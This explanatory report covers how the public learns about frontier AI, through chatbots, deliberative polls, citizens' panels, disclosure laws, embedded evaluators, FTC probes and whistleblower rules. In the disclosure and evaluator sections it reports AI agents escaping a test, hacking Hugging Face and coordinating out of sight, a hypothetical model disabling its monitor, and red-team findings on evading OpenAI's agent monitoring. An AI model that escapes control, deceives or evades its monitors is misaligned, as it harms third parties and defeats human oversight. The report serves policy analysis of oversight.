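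The two findings are compatible, since people can learn more truths than falsehoods from a source that is wrong one time in seven. But the errors probably do more harm to people who know less, because they are less likely to notice them. For example, someone who doesn't already know the deadline for registering to vote may believe a chatbot that gets it wrong and miss the election.

Who benefits also depends on who uses chatbots. Upper-income Americans are about 1.6 times as likely as lower-income ones to use them. If users in both groups asked about politics equally often, each lower-income user would have to learn about 1.6 times as much as each upper-income user to keep the gap from growing. They might, because beginners have more to learn and may value simple explanations more. An inexpensive trial could settle this by comparing how much people with different levels of schooling learn.

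### Can a chatbot explain its maker?

A chatbot could help people understand a company's published documents. Few citizens will read Anthropic's long risk report from August 2026, but they could ask Claude what it says about failed safeguards and what its technical terms mean. This could help people with little schooling most, because they have the most trouble with such documents.

A chatbot can't reveal a test result that is neither in its training data nor in anything it can look up, so users who ask it about its maker learn what the company has already told the public. They may not realise this, because a chatbot that answers every question fluently can seem to have inside knowledge of the company.

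The company also decides how to train its chatbot to talk about the company. It could train the chatbot to mention a reassuring fact first, or to describe an accident in the company's own words, without making it lie. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 already showed that a company can shape answers without customers noticing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

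None of this shows that any company has trained its chatbot to flatter the company. An outside group could check by asking every leading chatbot the same hundred questions about each company's safety record. If each chatbot made more mistakes in favour of its own maker than in favour of other companies, people would know to ask a rival's chatbot about that maker. This would help less with facts that make the whole industry look bad.

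### How a deliberative poll works

Another approach is to teach a small group thoroughly and tell the rest of the public what its members think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to do this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the same people to a meeting, which usually lasts a weekend. They often pay participants' expenses. Participants get written material that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups with a trained moderator, agree on questions, and put these to experts and politicians who disagree with each other. They then answer the original survey again. A control group answers the same questions without attending, so organisers can tell whether opinions would have changed anyway.

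The random sample is important because an open meeting would attract people who already care. Sampling only partly solves this problem, because people can refuse the invitation. For the first deliberative poll, on crime, the organisers interviewed 869 people in Britain, and 301 of them came to Manchester for a weekend in 1994. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported that the participants answered factual questions better afterwards. Many also changed their minds. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent.

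It is harder to find out whether the least informed gained the most. The best evidence comes from a similar experiment, reported in *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011). In 2006, twelve members of the US Congress discussed immigration with small groups of randomly chosen constituents. The constituents learnt a good deal, mostly because knowing they would take part made them pay more attention to immigration outside the meetings. How much they gained was unrelated to how much they already knew about politics. Unlike most free courses, such meetings therefore wouldn't widen a gap among participants, but they wouldn't narrow it either.

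In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin and colleagues used data from 21 deliberative polls to examine whether educated people dominate the discussion. They found no strong or regular tendency for a group's opinions to move towards those its more advantaged members initially held.

Some effects of deliberation last. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues in a project called America in One Room. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues reported that participants still differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later, and linked the difference to their increased political engagement. Greater engagement doesn't mean they remembered what they had learnt, but engaged people are more likely to keep learning.

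Deliberative polls are limited by their size. If each one taught 500 people, it would take about half a million polls to reach every American adult. A deliberative poll can show citizens and politicians what the public would think if it knew more, but it does almost nothing directly to inform people who don't take part.

### Passing on what a panel learnt

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about two dozen voters chosen to reflect the state's population spent several days studying a ballot measure. They questioned its supporters, its opponents and independent experts, then wrote a short statement of the most important facts and arguments. The state printed this statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every voter.

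*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil and colleagues, 2018) examined the review's statement on a proposal for longer compulsory prison sentences. In an online experiment, reading the statement improved voters' knowledge of the issue and changed how some of them intended to vote. A telephone survey of actual voters gave more mixed results. The experiment is better evidence because people in the survey who chose to read the statement may have differed from those who didn't.

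The statement should help busy voters, since it takes a few minutes to read and other ordinary voters wrote it. But it is still a page of text, and people who dislike reading about politics are the most likely to skip it. The experiment can't show whether the review narrowed the gap across Oregon. To find out, researchers would need to know who reads the pamphlet at home and how much voters with different levels of schooling learn from it.

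### Citizens' panels on AI

Several such groups have discussed AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, the Belgian government had 60 randomly chosen residents spend three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. The same year, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reported on a deliberative poll that Meta, an AI developer, had commissioned, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, including where they should get their information and how human they should seem.

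These are reasonable questions for the public, and participants can answer them without secret information. But asking how a chatbot should talk to its users takes for granted that the company will build it. A panel free to choose its own subject might have asked what Meta's safety tests had found, or whether outsiders should be able to stop a release. The risk of industry funding lies in who chooses the question. The money doesn't necessarily distort the discussion itself, and Stanford's involvement gives some protection. A public body could reduce the risk by collecting money from all the large developers and letting participants set part of the agenda.

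Choosing experts poses a similar problem. Organisers usually ask an advisory group with members from all sides to approve the speakers, which works well when the sides are clear. With frontier AI, company staff may not be free to say what they know, and outside experts haven't seen the latest results. A panel should hear from both and be told plainly which questions none of the speakers can answer.

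Panels are also expensive for the number of people they teach. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million for 150 members, or over €33,000 each. That would be far too much to spend on adult education, but it comes to less than ten cents for each of the country's 67 million people, which is cheap for advice to the government if the government listens.

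A government may not listen to a citizens' panel. President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken account of their work. Oregon's panel had no power over the government either, but its statement went to the voters who would make the decision. A panel on AI might do better to address voters or a legislature shortly before a vote than to send a report to a minister.

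### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they narrow a knowledge gap, not by how well they teach. The media literacy studies, for instance, provide good evidence of learning but little evidence about gaps.

| Measure | Did those who knew least gain more? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sesame Street | Probably in school progress, probably not in basic skills | Into the school years |
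| 2. Heart-health campaign | Apparently, in one community | Unknown |
| 3. Public broadcasting | Gaps are smaller where it is strong, perhaps for other reasons | Unknown |
| 4. Deliberation | They gained about as much as others | Political engagement did, for a year |
| 5. Oregon's voter statement | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6. Media literacy teaching | Unknown | Unclear |
| 7. Chatbots | Unknown | Unknown |
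| 8. AI courses for adults | Unknown, and similar courses attract the educated | Unknown |

The order below third place is debatable. Deliberation has been tested in better experiments than public broadcasting, but they suggest that it leaves gaps among participants unchanged. Chatbots rank above AI courses because they have been tested in a randomised trial and the courses have not. A good trial that compared effects across education levels could move either of them up or down several places.

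The measures at the top reached people who weren't looking for them, while those at the bottom mostly depend on people seeking them out. In AI policy, though, governments have put most of their effort into courses and frameworks. It would make sense to spend some of their money on reaching less informed people where they already are, such as through popular television programmes, job centres and compulsory school lessons.

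Any of these measures could teach people about frontier AI, but only what somebody has made public. A broadcaster could explain why a model that can detect when it is being tested is hard to evaluate, and a school could teach the difference between a company's promise and an independent check. A citizens' panel might learn a little more, because it can question company staff and publicly report which questions they refused to answer.

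Oregon's method would be fairly easy to adapt. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could spend a week on the main companies' latest risk reports, question the companies and their critics, and write one page on what is known, what is disputed and what the companies won't disclose. A public broadcaster could turn the page into a short programme for people who wouldn't read it. To find out whether this narrowed the gap, researchers could send the page and the programme to a random half of a large sample, test everyone after a month and after a year, and report results separately for people who left school early.

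## Can disclosure rules and outside testers inform the public about AI companies?

A citizens' panel or a broadcaster can only pass on what somebody has made public. Suppose an AI company tests a model that only its own staff use, and in 4 of 100 runs the model switches off a program meant to monitor it. A voter who cares about AI safety might want to know this before an election. In California, where several of the leading companies are based, the public could find out in the following ways.

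| Step | What could pass the fact on | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester to managers | The safety plan the company has to follow | Nobody reads the test log closely |
| Company to the state | A regular summary of risks from internal use | The summary leaves out the result |
| Company to the public | A safety report when it releases the model | It never releases the model |
| Employee to officials | A whistleblower's report | The employee fears dismissal |
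| Outside tester to the public | A published review | The company doesn't let testers in, or removes the result |
| Published document to voters | A journalist or researcher | Nobody notices the result |

### What California's law passes on

Senate Bill 53 covers internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The text in AGORA requires a summary of the assessment but not the test results, so the office might never see the figure of 4 in 100. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

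Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring meets it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the deception shows such a risk.

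The public will get anonymised, combined information about these incidents once a year. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code makes the first report due on 1 January 2027. If a company discovers an incident on 2 January 2027, the public may have to wait until 2028 to read about it.

People learn more when a company releases a model, because a large developer must then publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside testers were involved. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, so the Attorney General can check it later. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours' revenue even for a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million a year.

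### The hack that didn't count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. California's AI safety law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

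This is less surprising given how the law defines an incident. It counts a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, and the damage to Hugging Face was presumably far below $1 billion. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have counted either. A law can therefore exclude the failures that would most help officials anticipate future ones, because those failures did little harm.

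OpenAI had opposed Senate Bill 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These plans don't require companies to report anything until they become binding rules.

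### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 companies don't yet have to comply.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

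| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Safety plans, reports on released models, yearly incident totals | Safety plans and reports on released models | Summaries, where the code considers them necessary |
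| Internal deployment | Confidential summaries | Incident reports must say whether it was involved | Unclear for models never sold |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must also give the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most powerful models by the time the model goes on the market. If the company in the example sold its model in Europe, it would therefore have to tell European officials much more than Californian ones. Its obligations would be less certain if it kept the model for its own use, because the AI Act's preamble exempts models used in purely internal processes, with some conditions, but then adds that the most powerful models should always be covered.

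New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, while California's 15-day deadline starts when it discovers one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that spends a month investigating might miss both deadlines, or might argue that New York's hadn't started. The final New York law dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the new office can make further rules, so New York could require more without passing another law.

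Federal law could override both states. By its own terms, Senate Bill 53 doesn't apply where federal law takes precedence. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order can't repeal a state law. By early December 2026, Congress had debated the question but hadn't passed a general law on frontier AI.

An override might also leave the public with less information than before. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's leaked bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A smaller change is also possible, since both states can let companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, though California can do so only if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter.

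In Europe, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest. These duties are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

### What companies disclose by choice

Many companies published safety reports before any law required it, but sometimes only after releasing the model. In 2025, Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release, and xAI published one for Grok 4 after about six weeks. California's law has made a difference to this timing, because it now requires a report by the day of release.

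The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures voluntary disclosure more broadly. Its researchers, mostly from Stanford, score each company out of 100, with one point for each item it discloses about its main model, such as where the training data came from, how much energy training used, how the company tested for risks and how it monitors customers' use. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

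| Average score out of 100 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in that year's index | 58 | 41 |
| The nine companies in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | 49 | 41 |

The average in the first index, in 2023, was 37, so scores rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. But much of the latest fall came from changes in which companies the index covered, since the nine companies scored in both years lost only 6 points on average. The three frontier companies in the table lost slightly more. The researchers also changed many of the questions, which could explain some of that 6-point loss.

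A company can score well on this index without telling the public much about danger. Disclosing energy use earns as much credit as disclosing the results of a risk test, and the index covers a company's main released model rather than the models it uses internally. It also doesn't measure whether what a company discloses is true. IBM's score shows that a company can be far more open, but IBM doesn't build the most capable models and may have fewer secrets that rivals want.

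Long reports have the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that his company's safety reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. She is right, though Amodei made the point as a reason to give outsiders access.

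### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. They found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring.

The outside testers who red-teamed OpenAI's internal agent monitoring systems had much better access than outside testers usually get. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the instructions given to the monitoring model, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had to use OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building, and someone from the company escorted them there (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

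The two researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff only. A shorter public account came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. Before it was published, OpenAI removed the details of one method for hiding an agent's actions. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR described the exercise as a trial of deep access rather than an attempt at full public transparency.

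OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, and that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR hasn't checked the fixes. METR's account describes the system as it was on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The public therefore learnt in October about weaknesses that may no longer have existed, and couldn't find out about any new ones.

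Still, the public now knows something that OpenAI would probably have described more favorably in its own reports, or left out. Outsiders also have a reason to look for problems that staff might have got used to.

For METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face hack, two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but the company invited them back twice because the first data was inadequate. At the top of their report, they wrote that, apart from the cases they pointed out, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but this statement lets them learn from people who did see it whether it mattered. They have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting the company about itself. Other evaluators could include the same kind of statement in their reports.

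### Evaluators who stay

Outside evaluators who visit a company for three weeks can miss what happens after they leave. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law should require this of frontier companies.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal to require AI companies to assess the risks whenever they start developing a new model or want to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed private auditor would check their work and stage mock cyberattacks to see whether someone could steal the models. Separate evaluators inside each company would verify its safety practices. Amodei argues that without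 these evaluators, the public would find it difficult to trust what AI companies say.

In the example, an evaluator working in the company's offices might see the 4 failures in 100 runs the week they happened, even if the company never released the model. Neither California's incident reports nor its reports on released models would include them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without the company's approval, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Both reports can be true if Anthropic can redact details but not block conclusions.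 How much the public learns depends largely on which findings Anthropic has removed, and six people can't monitor everything that a company with thousands of employees does.

Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. So Anthropic is paying a firm that will judge it, and Accenture may not want to lose a large customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said money pooled from several companies or provided by the government would be better. Company auditors have had this conflict of interest for a century. Regulators have reduced it by licensing auditors and punishing those who approve false accounts, but nobody does either for AI evaluators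 yet.

Other companies have promised something similar. The voluntary accord that Anthropic and five others signed with President Trump on 29 September includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

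Apollo Research, one of the four, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when they make decisions. It proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims made by a developer, try to disprove them, and report the outcome publicly. This would help ordinary readers, because a finding such as "the company said its monitor covers every training run, and it doesn't" is much easier to follow than a general discussion of risk.

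Other critics object to who is making the proposals. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow down. David Sacks, the president's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites an outside group's report that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

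These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the law alone. They are weaker reasons to oppose putting evaluators inside companies, because a company that wants to mislead the public has more to fear from them than an honest company does. A legislature could adopt Amodei's idea but choose, pay and protect the evaluators itself.

### Documents that companies have to hand over

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can demand information from AI companies without their consent. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands,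 according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The commission is investigating whether the companies broke the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, a comparison no transparency report makes. In the example, it could ask for the test log and any public statement that the company's models never interfere with monitoring.

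But the public may see very little of this for years. People can't use freedom-of-information requests to get documents that companies hand over under such a demand. They usually learn what the commission found when it sues a company or announces a settlement, and if it drops the investigation, they may never find out. The commission also needs a statement that could be deceptive before it can investigate deception, so companies may promise less. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

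### Whistleblowers and three dismissals

An employee who knows about the failed test could report it. Senate Bill 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

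The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains the model, or a receptionist who overhears something, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that a company is breaking the law, but a dangerous practice may be legal. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified under the AI law. These rules also protect reports to officials and managers, whereas he posted his warning on X.

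The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They apply to workers of any kind and can protect someone who goes to the press if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent.

California's list of people whom an employee may safely tell does not include METR or any other outside evaluator. This became important in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" by breaking its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he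 communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages and the company's investigation are private. Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs a rule against staff sending its secrets to anyone they like, but it could also use that rule against people who tell evaluators embarrassing things. Whoever is right, staff who have just seen three colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less, and even an evaluator with access to every document needs staff to explain which ones matter. A law that requires outside evaluators should therefore also protect employees who answer their questions.

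### Does anyone read the reports?

Even if the failed test gets past all these obstacles and into a published report, the public may not read it. Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August would take an average reader about five hours. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households that visited the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Voters have even less reason to read a safety report, since they aren't about to buy anything.

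Simpler information doesn't always help either. Los Angeles made restaurants display a hygiene grade from 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the case with more data and concluded that a salmonella outbreak before the change explained the fall better than the grades did.

A report can inform people who never read it if somebody else reads it and passes on the findings. In 1989, the US government first published how much toxic waste individual factories released. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that the companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication. Few citizens looked up the figures, but journalists and investors did,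 and companies knew they would.

AI reports already work like this to some extent. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards for its contractors' chats was one item in that long August report, and most people who know about it probably learned of it from a news story. Specialists such as Mowshowitz read documents that few reporters have time to read, and reporters can then use their summaries.

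Relying on journalists to inform the public has drawbacks. They prefer stories with a victim or a villain, so a story about a model sending the police a false tip gets more attention than one about a company's tests no longer measuring anything. Reporters also depend on companies for interviews and early access. And people who read little news may hear nothing about a problem, however well it has been explained.

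The toxic waste figures were also easier to use, because factories had to report the same quantities in the same way every year. A reporter could rank them in an afternoon. Each AI company writes safety reports in its own format, using its own tests and definition of a serious risk. A law could require one standard page listing the number of safeguards that failed, how long each failure lasted, how many days passed before the company told anyone, and how many unreleased models the company uses. Companies might look for failures less if finding them was embarrassing, so the page should also include how much they searched.

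Such a page would pose little security risk, but other kinds of disclosure are riskier. Publishing the method that OpenAI removed from METR's account could have helped someone copy it before the company had fixed the flaw. A government office that collects many companies' secret reports is an attractive target for hackers, and every evaluator inside a company is one more person a rival or foreign government could try to bribe for information or a laptop. OpenAI's rule that the researchers' devices stay in the building reduces that risk without keeping the findings from the public. When the details of a flaw are dangerous, an evaluator can often wait to publish them until the company has fixed it.
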